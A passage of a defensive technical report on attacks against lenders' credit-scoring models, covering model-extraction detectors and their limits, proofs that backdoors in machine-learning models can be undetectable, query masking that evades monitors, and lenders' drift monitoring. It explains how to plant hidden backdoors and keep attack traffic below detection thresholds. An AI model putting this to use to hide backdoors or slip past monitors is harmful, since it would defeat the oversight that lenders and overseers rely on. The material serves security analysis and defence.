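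In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026), Liu, Guo and Dong applied MMD to traffic from many users at once. Their detector compares each window of 1,500 text queries sent to a language model with past honest traffic. They set the threshold by comparing honest batches with one another and taking a value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

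The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows on average. It caught 59.0% of windows in which an attacker sent 5% of the queries, 93.7% when the attacker sent 10%, and all of them when the attacker sent 25% or more. The detector needed large windows. In a test on five of the 14 pairs of attack and honest traffic, with the attacker sending 10% of the queries, it caught only 4.8% of attacks using windows of 100 queries, but 93.6% using windows of 1,500.

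Liu and colleagues also let an attacker choose queries that looked more like honest traffic. In one test, this lowered the detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. An attacker can do more damage by getting queries into the supposedly honest traffic that the detector uses for comparison. When 5% of that traffic came from an attacker, the detector wrongly flagged 63% of honest windows and caught almost none of the windows with a 5% attack share. A lender that has never looked for extraction can't be sure that its past traffic is free of attack queries.

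In the same study, Liu and colleagues found that PRADA's original method transferred badly to text, raising alarms for 51.6% of honest users and only 49.0% of attackers. Loan records differ from both images and text, so the rates for PRADA, VarDetect and the 2026 detector are not reliable estimates for a lender.

### When honest applicants ask once and brokers ask thousands of times

These monitors are mostly designed for services where honest users send many queries, but a loan applicant doesn't. PRADA and VarDetect need about 100 queries from one user before they can run a test, so they would never test a normal applicant. The method of Kesarwani and colleagues measures the volume of a box around a user's queries, which is zero for a single query. An outsider who posed as 21 applicants, with one query each, could therefore copy a 20-feature model exactly before any of the three monitors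 raised an alarm.

The lender can group applications that share a device, network address or phone number and test each group. However, this would also group people who share a household or library, and a careful attacker could avoid sharing anything. A stronger measure is to return a score only after confirming that the applicant exists and has asked for it. The Experian interface described earlier required no such proof. Inventing 21 people who pass an identity check is much harder than typing 21 sets of numbers, and copying a decision tree might require more than a thousand invented people.

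Testing all traffic together avoids the need to identify users. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would fill a window of 1,500 in five or six days. If the false-positive rate were really 0.3%, it would get about one false alarm every five years, but an advertising campaign aimed at students could shift the traffic as much as an attack. The chance of detection would depend on how quickly the attacker sent the queries. An outsider who sent the 1,722 queries for the German Credit tree over two weeks would make up about 31% of the traffic, and the 2026 detector caught every attack at that share in its tests. Spread over a year, the same queries would make up only 1.7%. The 21 queries for a scorecard would be at most 1.4% of one window.

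Brokers and partner lenders send enough queries to test individually, but their clients aren't typical of the lender's customers. A broker for self-employed builders, for example, will always look unusual compared with the training data. The lender can avoid a permanent false alarm by comparing each broker with its own past traffic, although this fails if an attacker already controlled the broker's account. The lender should also expect legitimate series of similar queries, since brokers try several loan amounts for the same client.

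An intruder with a partner's stolen login can hide queries among the partner's real ones. If the partner sends 2,000 a day and the intruder adds 21, the attack is about 1% of the day's traffic, well below the smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested. The lender could instead send the partner a daily list of the applications it has scored and ask the partner to match them to its own files. The 21 extra queries would have no matching client, however ordinary they looked, unless the intruder could also add false clients to the partner's records.

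## What mathematical proofs say about the limits of detection

An experiment tests a detector only against the attacks that someone tried. A proof can cover every attack or every detector of a given kind, but only if its assumptions hold, and these often fit images or abstract data better than loan records. The proofs below concern detectors that examine an application, a model or a stream of queries by itself. They do not rule out checks that use other evidence, such as a second copy of a bureau file or the hash of an approved model.

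### Why flagging an alteration is almost as hard as resisting it

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every alteration up to a distance ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every alteration up to ε/2. Flagging an altered input is therefore only slightly easier than classifying it correctly. Many researchers had assumed the advantage was larger, since a detector doesn't have to work out what the genuine record was.

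The detector in this theorem either decides on a record or rejects it as suspicious. It is robust for a genuine record if it decides that record correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either makes the same correct decision or rejects. The new classifier has two steps:

1. It runs the detector on the record it receives and uses the detector's decision if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects the record, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 for a record that the detector accepts, and uses the decision on that one.

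Suppose an applicant's genuine debt ratio is 0.45, the correct decision is to refuse, and the detector is robust up to a distance of 0.10. An intruder changes the ratio to 0.40, and the detector rejects the record. The classifier then searches from 0.35 to 0.45 for a record that the detector accepts. It must find one, because the genuine record is in that range. Every ratio in the range is within 0.10 of the genuine one, and within that distance the detector never accepts a record that would get the wrong decision. The classifier therefore refuses the applicant without identifying the genuine ratio.

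The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third record is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The search in the second step can take impossibly long for a neural network with many inputs, so Tramèr does not offer the classifier as a practical tool. The search may be faster on loan data. If an outsider can change only three features, each to one of 20 values, it covers 8,000 records, which takes less than a second at 10,000 scores a second. A robust detector for such data would therefore also give the lender a usable robust classifier.

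### Checking a detector's claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors for images. Their stated results imply a minimum accuracy under attack, which is 100% minus the model's ordinary error rate, the false positive rate and the rate of missed alterations. For one detector, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, so the minimum accuracy was 56% for alterations up to a distance of 4. The theorem then implies that a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a distance of 2 exists, but the best one that Tramèr knew of had an accuracy of 10%.

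For 12 of the 14 detectors, the stated results implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of the papers reported a breakthrough. The results could still be right, because a very slow classifier might beat the best fast ones. Tramèr thinks that unlikely, since a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A simpler explanation is that most of the developers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

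A lender can apply the same arithmetic to a vendor's claims. Suppose a vendor's detector misses 10% of alterations and flags 5% of honest applications, and the scoring model is wrong about 20% of applicants. These rates imply an accuracy under attack of at least 65%. If the best hardened model reaches only 40% against alterations half as large, the lender should ask whether the vendor looked for the worst alteration of each record or averaged over a few known attacks.

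### What distance means for a loan record

For images, distance measures how much the pixels change. For a loan record, a lender could count the changed entries, which also works for categories such as type of job. This count obeys the triangle inequality, so the theorem still applies. Domain constraints don't affect the theorem either, because the search can skip records that break a rule, and the genuine record never breaks one.

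But the theorem is much weaker for small attacks when an attack's size is measured by the number of entries it changes. By the theorem, a detector that catches any single changed entry yields a classifier that withstands half a change, which guarantees nothing because changes come in whole numbers. The theorem therefore does not rule out an excellent detector for the deletion of one missed payment. Similarly, the check digit in an account number exposes a single mistyped digit without showing what the right digit was.

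The theorem may not apply if distance measures the attacker's effort. Suppose an intruder can delete missed payments from a bureau file but can't add any, and reduces an applicant's count from one to zero. The classifier's search would include records with two missed payments, since the intruder could have started from one of those. But the intruder could not have turned this applicant's record into one of them, so the detector's guarantee doesn't cover them. Tramèr notes a similar gap for attacks that cover a patch of an image, because patch size is not a true distance.

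Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to ε. The detector rejects a record if any other record within ε/2 of it gets a different decision. In lending, this would flag honest applicants near the cutoff. The proof also requires a valid record halfway between the genuine one and the altered one. If an intruder changes monthly repayments and the debt ratio together, as in the earlier example, no valid record lies halfway, because changing only one breaks the domain constraint.

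An intruder who can write to the database may not have to keep alterations small. The test of one of the 14 detectors allowed changes larger than the average gap between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another. A single deletion can have the same effect on loan data. If the intruder deletes the missed payment from the record of the applicant with 571 points, the record becomes identical to that of an honest applicant with 594. No test that uses only the record can tell the two apart, so the lender has to compare it with another source.

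### A backdoor that no test application can reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* introduces its results with a loan example. A bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans using the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the model on records it held back and finds it accurate. However, Snoogle has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. Snoogle then sells these alterations as a "profile-cleaning" service.

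The paper's simplest construction uses a digital signature. Snoogle makes a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, and builds the public key into the model. The model treats one part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever decision the signed part requests. Otherwise it scores the application normally. The proof that testing can't reveal the backdoor is short:

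1. The honest model and the backdoored one differ only on applications that contain a valid signature.
2. A tester who found such an application without the secret key would have forged a signature.
3. Under a standard assumption of cryptography, no efficient method can forge one.
4. The tester will therefore see the same answers from both models, however cleverly they choose the applications.

Seeing some of Snoogle's altered applications doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one application.

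The signature has to fit inside the application. One common type takes 512 bits, which is too many for the input to a plain scorecard, since 20 features with 100 possible values each hold only about 133 bits in total. A shorter secret would fit, but it would weaken the guarantee. Free text or a long transaction history has enough room. A lender can reduce the available space by rounding amounts and grouping values into bands before the model receives them, which would also destroy a signature hidden in the last digits.

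The guarantee covers only testers who submit applications and read the decisions. Someone with the model's code might notice the signature check, although they still couldn't produce a valid signature. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, but it added considerable computing and required that nobody could look inside the model. Retraining the model a little does not reliably remove a backdoor, because *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* gives a way to modify any neural network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged.

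### A backdoor that survives full inspection

A second construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* remains hidden even from someone who can read every number in the model. It applies to networks trained with a method called Random Fourier Features, which decide by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

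Here $x$ is the application. The trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and uses the loan data only to fit the weights $w_i$.

Snoogle chooses a secret list of numbers $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an application then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if an application's three terms are −0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, they add up to −0.9 and the application is refused. Adding $k$ changes the terms to 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9, and the application is approved.

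The proof links these numbers to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Any efficient test that could distinguish Snoogle's $g_i$ from ordinary random numbers could also be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Snoogle does everything else honestly, so examining the training data won't help the bank find the backdoor. Spectral signatures, which find some poisoned records, can't find it either unless the lattice problems are easier than cryptographers believe.

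In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the central part of the construction with ordinary numerical software. They found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in their numbers or behaviour. A few statistical tests can't show that every test would fail, so the guarantee still depends on the proof. But the experiment showed that an attacker wouldn't need specialist cryptographic tools.

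The construction has several weaknesses as an attack on a lender. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. It does not cover scorecards or tree ensembles. An extension to arbitrary neural networks relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Collins and colleagues note that the inputs must be continuous. Adding $k$ to a loan record might mean adding 0.37 to the number of missed payments, which a constraint check would catch. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because an investigator with the original and altered versions of one application could subtract the original from the altered version to get $k$.

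Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the backdoor's key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor's own. If so, the backdoor adds little to the risk the bank already runs from ordinary altered inputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a different backdoor for deep networks, which gives its owner pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. This guarantee requires the first layer to compress its input values into far fewer numbers. If it compresses $n$ values into $m$ numbers, the statistical difference between backdoored and clean networks is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 46 loan features compressed into ten numbers, that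 is 0.47, which is too large to guarantee much secrecy. For 5,000 values from a transaction history compressed into 50 numbers, it is 0.10.

### A dishonest trainer or a later intruder

Snoogle is a supplier with permission to build the model, so it is not a third party. The proofs concern a bank that receives a model and must decide whether an honest trainer could have produced it. A bank that has already approved a model has an easier task, because adding a backdoor after approval changes the file's hash, even if the backdoor is perfectly hidden.

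The proofs therefore matter for outside attacks mainly when an intruder gets into the training system, at the bank or its supplier, before the model is approved. To plant the Random Fourier Features backdoor, the intruder only needs to control the source of random numbers. If the bank retrains the model with the same compromised random numbers, it will get the same backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that the bank supply the random numbers itself, or have several servers generate them together so that only one of them needs to be honest. The supplier would then prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. This suits a bank that buys only computing power. It is much harder to use if the bank is paying for the supplier's expertise, because the bank may not know what the right program is.

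### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without first detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. In a simplified version for the toy scorecard, suppose the bank distrusts the model's answer for an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and one missed payment. The bank instead runs the model on three other applications.

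| Application | Debt ratio | Missed payments | ln(odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A + B − C | 0.30 | 1 | 2.4 |

Because the scorecard is linear, adding A and B and subtracting C gives the correct answer for the applicant, 2.4, without submitting her application. The real method chooses substitutes at random, so that each one by itself looks like an ordinary application, and combines many results. Random substitutes seldom trigger a backdoor, because one that affected many ordinary applications would make the model visibly inaccurate.

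Smoothing, a simpler method, averages the model's answers over slightly changed copies of an application. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proposed it, but warned that it fails if the attacker's alterations are larger than the changes used for smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a dishonest trainer can corrupt the answers for a whole group of similar applications. Their own substitutes avoid this problem because they don't have to resemble the original.

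Their guarantees hold for any suspect model, but they rest on assumptions about how borrowers really repay. One version requires the true outcomes to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the features. Another covers certain functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees. The long use of scorecards suggests that a linear formula is often a fair approximation, but default is noisy, and nobody has tested the method on loans. A lender whose data satisfied the linear assumption could also fit its own scorecard in minutes and discard the suspect model.

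*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that a defender can protect decision trees very quickly with another method, counting the questions an application passes through. If all combinations of yes-or-no answers are equally common, a rule that affects only one application in a million has to sit about 20 questions deep. A random application is unlikely to go that deep in a reasonably sized tree without a backdoor, so a very long path is suspicious.

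Loan features are not evenly distributed. The toy backdoor needs only two extra questions, about job code 47 and a €7,350 loan, because that combination is already rare. Counting the genuine records that reach each end point, as in the pruning method described earlier, would be a better guide than depth.

### Copying a scorecard with ordinary applications

PRADA, VarDetect and similar monitors are designed to detect model copying from the pattern of a user's queries. If an outsider's queries come from the same population as honest applications, any test of their content will flag the outsider exactly as often as it flags an honest user with the same number of queries. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% will therefore have a detection rate of 1%.

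The next question is whether such queries are enough to copy the model. Suppose the lender answers only "approve" or "decline", and its scorecard has 15 weights, including the constant that sets the cutoff. If each weight can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, possible scorecards. The outsider collects answers to $m$ random applications and picks any scorecard that reproduces them all.

Call a scorecard bad if it disagrees with the lender on more than 1% of ordinary applications. A bad scorecard matches the lender's answer to one random application with a probability of less than 0.99, and matches all $m$ answers with a probability of less than $0.99^m$. The chance that any bad scorecard passes is therefore at most $10^{30}\times0.99^m$. To keep this below 1%, it is enough to have

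$$m \ge \frac{\ln 10^{30}+\ln 100}{0.01} = \frac{69.1+4.6}{0.01}\approx 7{,}400$$

With about 7,400 ordinary applications, the outsider can be 99% sure of getting a copy that makes the same decision for at least 99% of applicants. The calculation doesn't include the computing needed to find a matching scorecard, which should be modest for 15 weights.

The bound assumes that the lender's model is one of these 10³⁰ scorecards. If the lender uses a tree ensemble, perhaps no scorecard fits all the answers. By a standard bound, an outsider would then need at most about 1.5 million applications to come within one percentage point of the best scorecard, and even that scorecard might be a poor copy of the lender's model. Both numbers are upper limits, so an outsider might succeed with fewer applications.

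If the lender returns exact scores, the outsider can solve for the weights as described earlier, and 15 ordinary applications are usually enough. If the lender returns only approve-or-decline answers, copying the model takes far more queries with ordinary-looking applications than with carefully chosen inputs, and the volume may expose the attack. At a lender with 100,000 applications a year, sending 7,400 queries over two weeks would almost triple the usual traffic, while spreading them over a year would increase it by 7.4%. The proof also doesn't show that the outsider would pass identity checks.

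### Disguising queries that would look strange

Outsiders who submit only ordinary applications may not be able to copy a large decision tree, because no known efficient method learns such trees from random examples in general. Outsiders who choose their own queries can learn the trees efficiently, but a monitor might notice that the queries were chosen. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, proved that chosen queries can look random and still be useful for learning.

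In this method, the learner collects random examples and combines them with a secret and some noise to make masks. A mask changes some of the yes-or-no answers in a chosen query. For example, the mask 0110 changes 1011 to 1101. The observer sees only the masked queries, but the learner knows how the masks were made and can combine the model's many responses to recover a good approximation of the tree.

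The proof assumes that it is hard to solve Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of finding a hidden pattern in sums of bits when some of the sums are wrong. An efficient monitor that could distinguish the masked queries from random ones could also be used to solve this problem. Canetti and Karchmer say their method therefore gets around monitors that try to separate honest users from copiers by their queries.

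This is less of a threat to lenders than it first appears, because the masked queries look like random strings in which every combination of yes-or-no answers is equally likely. A constraint check would reject many random loan records for implausible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The method would have to be adapted to imitate real applicants to have the same effect on a lender's monitor.

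### How much a small difference helps the monitor

Attackers who imitate honest users imperfectly can still be hard to catch. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. No test can distinguish these attackers from a group of honest accounts that behaves exactly like them. If such a group appears in 20% of weeks and the monitor may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks, Khilar's limit on the detection rate is 1% divided by 20%, or 5%.

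When the two groups do differ, a small difference delays detection without preventing it. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a weekly statistical difference $D$ between traffic with and without the attack, the best test needs on average about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}\text{ weeks}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, a difference of 0.5 takes about nine weeks to detect and a difference of 0.05 takes about 92. The formula assumes that the attack continues and that one week's traffic is independent of the next.

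Khilar also derived how far an attacker can favour useful queries. If a share $p$ of honest queries is useful, an attacker who sends $n$ queries can add only about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$ useful ones beyond the expected number before a good test could detect the excess. Suppose 5% of applications fall near the cutoff, where an approve-or-decline answer is most informative. Of 2,000 queries, 100 would normally fall there, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ an attacker could add about 30 more. Sending 8,000 queries raises the normal number to 400 but only doubles the possible excess, to about 59.

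Khilar's tests on real chatbot traffic fit the theory. In 86% to 100% of the 17 weeks kept back for a final test, the three main detectors caught attacks that used a mathematics dataset. They caught none of the attacks that used random prompts from real users. The attackers controlled at least 14% of the accounts in these tests, far more than a large provider would expect, so detection would probably be harder in practice.

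Other monitors look for queries that resemble one another, because an outsider searching for a change that reverses a decision sends similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) proves upper limits on how often such monitors can detect an attack. These limits depend on the false-positive rate that the owner accepts.

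In Khilar's experiments, attacks that escaped every detector improved the attacker's copy of a language model at most 42% as much as an easily detected attack did, because few ordinary prompts taught the copy the skill the attacker wanted. Someone copying a scorecard doesn't have this problem, since ordinary applications are what the copy has to handle.

An intruder inside a broker's system can record the lender's answers to the broker's real clients without sending any queries. A broker with 2,000 applications a day would provide 7,400 answers within four days, and if the lender returned exact scores, the first 15 or so would be enough. Every query would match a real client, so the daily comparison of applications described earlier would show nothing wrong. The lender could limit the damage by returning decisions without scores, but only the broker would have a chance of detecting the intruder.

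## What lenders monitor in practice

Banks monitor their scoring models mainly to find out when a model no longer suits its applicants. The same checks can reveal a broad attack, but the usual alert levels are far too high to detect one that involves only a few dozen applications. A 2025 survey in India suggests many financial firms using AI don't run even these checks. None of the figures below measures how many firms could detect poisoned data.

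### The routine checks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how banks manage the risks of AI. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) reports that all the banks closely monitored models in use. They tracked measures such as stability and data quality against limits set during development, and some had an extra early-warning limit. Their main concern was drift, a gradual change in the data or in how the data relate to the outcome.

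The simplest checks on a credit-scoring model compare this month's applicants with those in the training data. The lender compares each input, for example by the share of applicants with a missed payment, then the spread of scores and the approval rate.

Many lenders also count overrides, which are model decisions that staff change. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just lost his job may refuse a loan the model approved. A rise in such refusals could mean that scores have become too high. Counting overrides works only if staff see the approvals, and staff did not see them in the BGL BNP Paribas overdraft system.

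A lender can also score the same applications with a second model, often a simpler one, and review those where the two disagree. An intruder who tampers with one model would also have to tamper with the other to keep them in agreement. If the intruder alters the bureau file instead, both models use the same false data and may agree on the wrong score.

The last check compares predicted defaults with actual ones. Lenders have to wait for repayment records to do this, but the check can be sensitive if they do it separately for each range of scores. Suppose the highest range holds 10,000 borrowers, of whom 50 (0.5%) normally default. If an intruder moves 50 people who never repay into this range, defaults double to 100. Chance alone typically changes the number by about seven, so the lender should notice.

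An intruder might instead raise accomplices' scores to just above the cutoff, in a range where 8% of 10,000 borrowers normally default. The lender would expect 800 defaults there, and chance typically moves that number by about 27, so 50 extra defaults could be mistaken for chance. An intruder who raises scores only as far as necessary is harder to catch than one who gives every accomplice an excellent score.

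### The population stability index

Lenders commonly summarise a change in scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and calculate

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the expected share of applicants in band $i$, usually taken from the training data, and $a_i$ is the actual share. No term is ever negative, so a gain in one band can't cancel a loss in another. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher counts as a major shift. These levels are rules of thumb. They don't depend on how many applications the lender has received, which turns out to matter a good deal.

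The table uses invented shares, with each of the ten score bands holding 10% of applicants in normal times. In the targeted attack, an intruder moves 0.5% of all applicants from the lowest band to the highest. In the broad attack, an intruder deletes missed payments from a large part of a bureau's files, which raises scores throughout.

| Score band | Expected | Targeted attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|---|
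| 1 (lowest) | 10% | 9.5% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 7 | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 10 (highest) | 10% | 10.5% | 14% |
| **PSI** | | **0.0005** | **0.115** |

For the targeted attack, only the lowest and highest bands contribute. The lowest adds −0.005 × ln 0.95, or 0.00026, and the highest adds 0.005 × ln 1.05, or 0.00024. The total, 0.0005, is 1/200 of the alert level of 0.1, although at a lender with 100,000 applications a year this attack covers 500 of them, ten times as many as in the earlier examples. To reach 0.1 in the same way, the intruder would have to move about 6,500 applicants, almost two-thirds of the lowest band.

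Lowering the alert level doesn't help much, because the share of applications in each band varies by chance. Even when nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of applications. With ten bands and 8,333 applications a month, that is 9/8,333, or 0.0011, about twice the value for the targeted attack. An alert level of 0.0005 would go off in about nine ordinary months out of ten. Over a whole year, the average PSI from chance falls to 0.00009, and 500 altered applications would stand out if nothing else had changed all year, which is unlikely. Fifty altered applications would give a PSI of 0.000005, well below the chance average even over a year.

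The index can also miss small score changes that affect many applicants. As a rough imitation of the 2022 Equifax error, suppose 12% of the applicants in every band above the lowest drop by one band. The middle bands each lose as many applicants as they gain, so only the top and bottom bands change in size, and the PSI is 0.003. The average score detects this kind of change better. If scores typically vary by 60 points between applicants, the average of 8,333 scores moves by about 0.7 points through chance, well below the 3-point fall estimated earlier for that error.

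The index is more promising when calculated separately for each broker, branch or data feed. If all 50 altered applications come through one broker who sends 1,000 a year, 5% of that broker's clients jump from the lowest band to the highest and the broker's PSI is 0.055. That is below the customary limit of 0.1 but about six times what chance would produce. A lender could instead set each broker's limit at the value the PSI would exceed by chance only 1% of the time, which is about 0.022 for 1,000 applications. With 100 such brokers, it would expect about one false alarm each time it ran the test, provided the brokers' ordinary clients hadn't changed. A careful intruder would spread the applications over many brokers to avoid detection.

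Changing the reference too often also makes gradual attacks harder to detect. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that fraud detection systems have to adapt continuously to customers' changing habits. Suppose a lender similarly adapts its monitor by comparing each month with the month before, and an intruder moves a further 0.5% of applicants from the lowest band to the highest every month. After 13 months, no monthly comparison will have exceeded 0.001, but a comparison with the original shares would give 0.1.

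### Attacks, recessions and advertising campaigns

The PSI depends only on the two sets of shares, so any cause that produces the same shares produces the same alarm. An advertising campaign aimed at people with savings could produce the figures in the table's last column. In a recession, incomes fall and missed payments rise, so scores drop much as they would if an intruder had added false missed payments to people's files. Causes can also offset each other, so an intruder who raises scores during a recession may bring the overall distribution back towards normal and prevent an alarm.

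The lender can narrow the search by looking at which checks moved together.

| Inputs | Logged scores | Approval rate | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Shifted | Shifted | The model, and the code that turns its output into points |
| Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | The applicants, and the sources of their data |
| Stable | Stable | Shifted | The cutoff, staff overrides, and the connection that carries the score |

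The first and third patterns point towards the lender's own systems, where known-answer tests and recomputed scores can confirm whether the fault is there. The second pattern is harder to diagnose because a recession, a marketing campaign and a mass alteration of bureau files each produce it. A recession should affect applicants from every source, while a marketing campaign should mainly affect the applicants it brought in, and the marketing department will know the date it began.

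If the cause is still unclear, the lender can take a random sample of the applicants behind the shift and check their records against another source, such as fresh bureau files or account transactions. If all the records in a sample of 100 match, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the group's records differ from that source. The check will miss false records if the second source contains the same false data, as a fresh bureau file would if someone had rewritten the bureau's own files.

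Retraining the model, the usual response to drift, is risky when the cause is an attack. MAS lists retraining, redeveloping and withdrawing the model among the ways banks resolve an alarm. Retraining is sensible if the applicants have really changed, but if an intruder has altered the stored records, it builds those alterations into the next model, and the new reference shares will make the altered data look normal.

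Some of the Singapore banks let certain models update themselves, mostly for uses such as fraud detection, where behaviour changes fast. According to MAS, these models have stricter controls, including extra checks on data quality and drift, and limits on what can change without approval. These are good precautions, but a drift check will miss poisoned records that are few or look ordinary, for the same reason the PSI does.

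Other practices in the MAS review would help a bank that suspected an attack. Banks used version control for training data, trained weights and code, so they could go back to an earlier model. They commonly documented the data, software versions, settings and random starting values used in training, which a bank would need to repeat the training and look for an edited file. A few had a switch to turn off AI in critical uses such as trading. Models from outside suppliers were a weak point because a supplier might not mention a change it considered immaterial, and some banks had tried to address this in their contracts.

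### Surveys of financial firms

The most detailed recent figures come from India's central bank, the RBI. Between February and May 2025, it surveyed 612 supervised firms, including banks, non-bank lenders and companies that buy bad debts. Together, the firms held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Of the 612, 127 (21%) were using or developing AI. The RBI's summary doesn't include the wording of the questions or a response rate. The percentages below refer to the 127 firms, and the counts are approximate.

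| Practice | Share | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | 37% | 47 |
| Monitoring for data or model drift | 21% | 27 |
| Audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Tools that explain outputs, such as SHAP | 15% | 19 |
| Real-time performance monitoring | 14% | 18 |
| Regular audits | 14% | 18 |

While 37% of the firms retrained their models, only 21% monitored drift, so at least 16% (about 20 firms) retrained without monitoring drift. Their next models could be trained on altered records without a routine check for changes in the data. RBI also found that most firms had no system for tracing data to their source. Without one, firms would struggle to run the source checks that could catch invented loans, or to identify which records to delete after an attack.

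The figure for audit logs is relevant to model extraction because a lender that keeps no record of queries can't look for a pattern in them, even afterwards. However, the Experian case suggests that keeping a log is not enough on its own.

These percentages probably make lenders with live scoring models look worse than they are. The 127 firms include some that were still developing AI and had nothing to monitor yet, and most respondents relied on simple rules or moderately complex models. Only 13.7% of the 583 AI applications the firms reported, or about 80, were for credit underwriting. Others included chatbots and marketing tools. A bank may also monitor its scorecard closely under older procedures that it doesn't think of as AI governance. But the firms were reporting to their supervisor, so they had a reason to make their controls sound good. All of these practices guard mainly against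 ordinary failure, so a firm could have all of them and never have tested a model against a deliberate attack.

In Europe the public evidence is thinner. Luxembourg's central bank (BCL) and financial regulator (CSSF) have surveyed the country's financial firms twice. BCL and CSSF's *Thematic review on the use of artificial intelligence* (2023) covers the first round, from October 2021 to January 2022, and includes a section on security testing. The second round ran from June to August 2024 and concentrated on generative AI, according to CSSF's *Second thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ABBL's *Artificial intelligence in finance* (2025), a summary by the national bankers' association, puts that round's sample at over 460 institutions. But answers from mid-2024 are weak evidence about defences at the end of 2026.

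Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, grew strongly between 2023 and 2024. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), which oversees the euro area's largest banks, held workshops on AI with 13 of them in 2025, giving special attention to credit scoring and fraud detection. The workshops were exploratory and led to no follow-up at individual banks. A sample of 13 banks can show supervisors how such systems work but is too small to estimate how common a given defence is.

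The CSSF's *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026) reports that in most cases firms scanned for weaknesses too seldom, and that they often fixed them too late. A considerable number also reviewed their network safeguards less often than the rules require. The notice gives no counts, but it reflects what the regulator saw at the firms it supervises. These lapses matter for scoring because an intruder who gets in through an unpatched server can edit a model or replace a score without any knowledge of machine learning. The 2017 Equifax theft began with an unpatched flaw.

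Attackers now exploit new weaknesses almost immediately, so the CSSF wants firms to assume in their planning that some attacks will succeed. This makes it more important for lenders to detect altered data and models once an intruder is inside.

### Poisoning as practitioners saw it in 2023, and tests on live models

Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payments company Worldline, thought in 2023 that fraudsters would find it extremely hard to poison a fraud detection system, because the training data are not online and the false transactions would be lost among the huge number processed every day. This may help explain why firms have given poisoning little attention, but the argument applies poorly to loans. A lender with 100,000 applications a year has a far smaller training set, and an intruder who can write to its database doesn't need to submit false applications. In Alparslan's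 later experiments, one mislabelled copy could change a chosen prediction, which shows that an attacker with a narrow aim doesn't need many false records.

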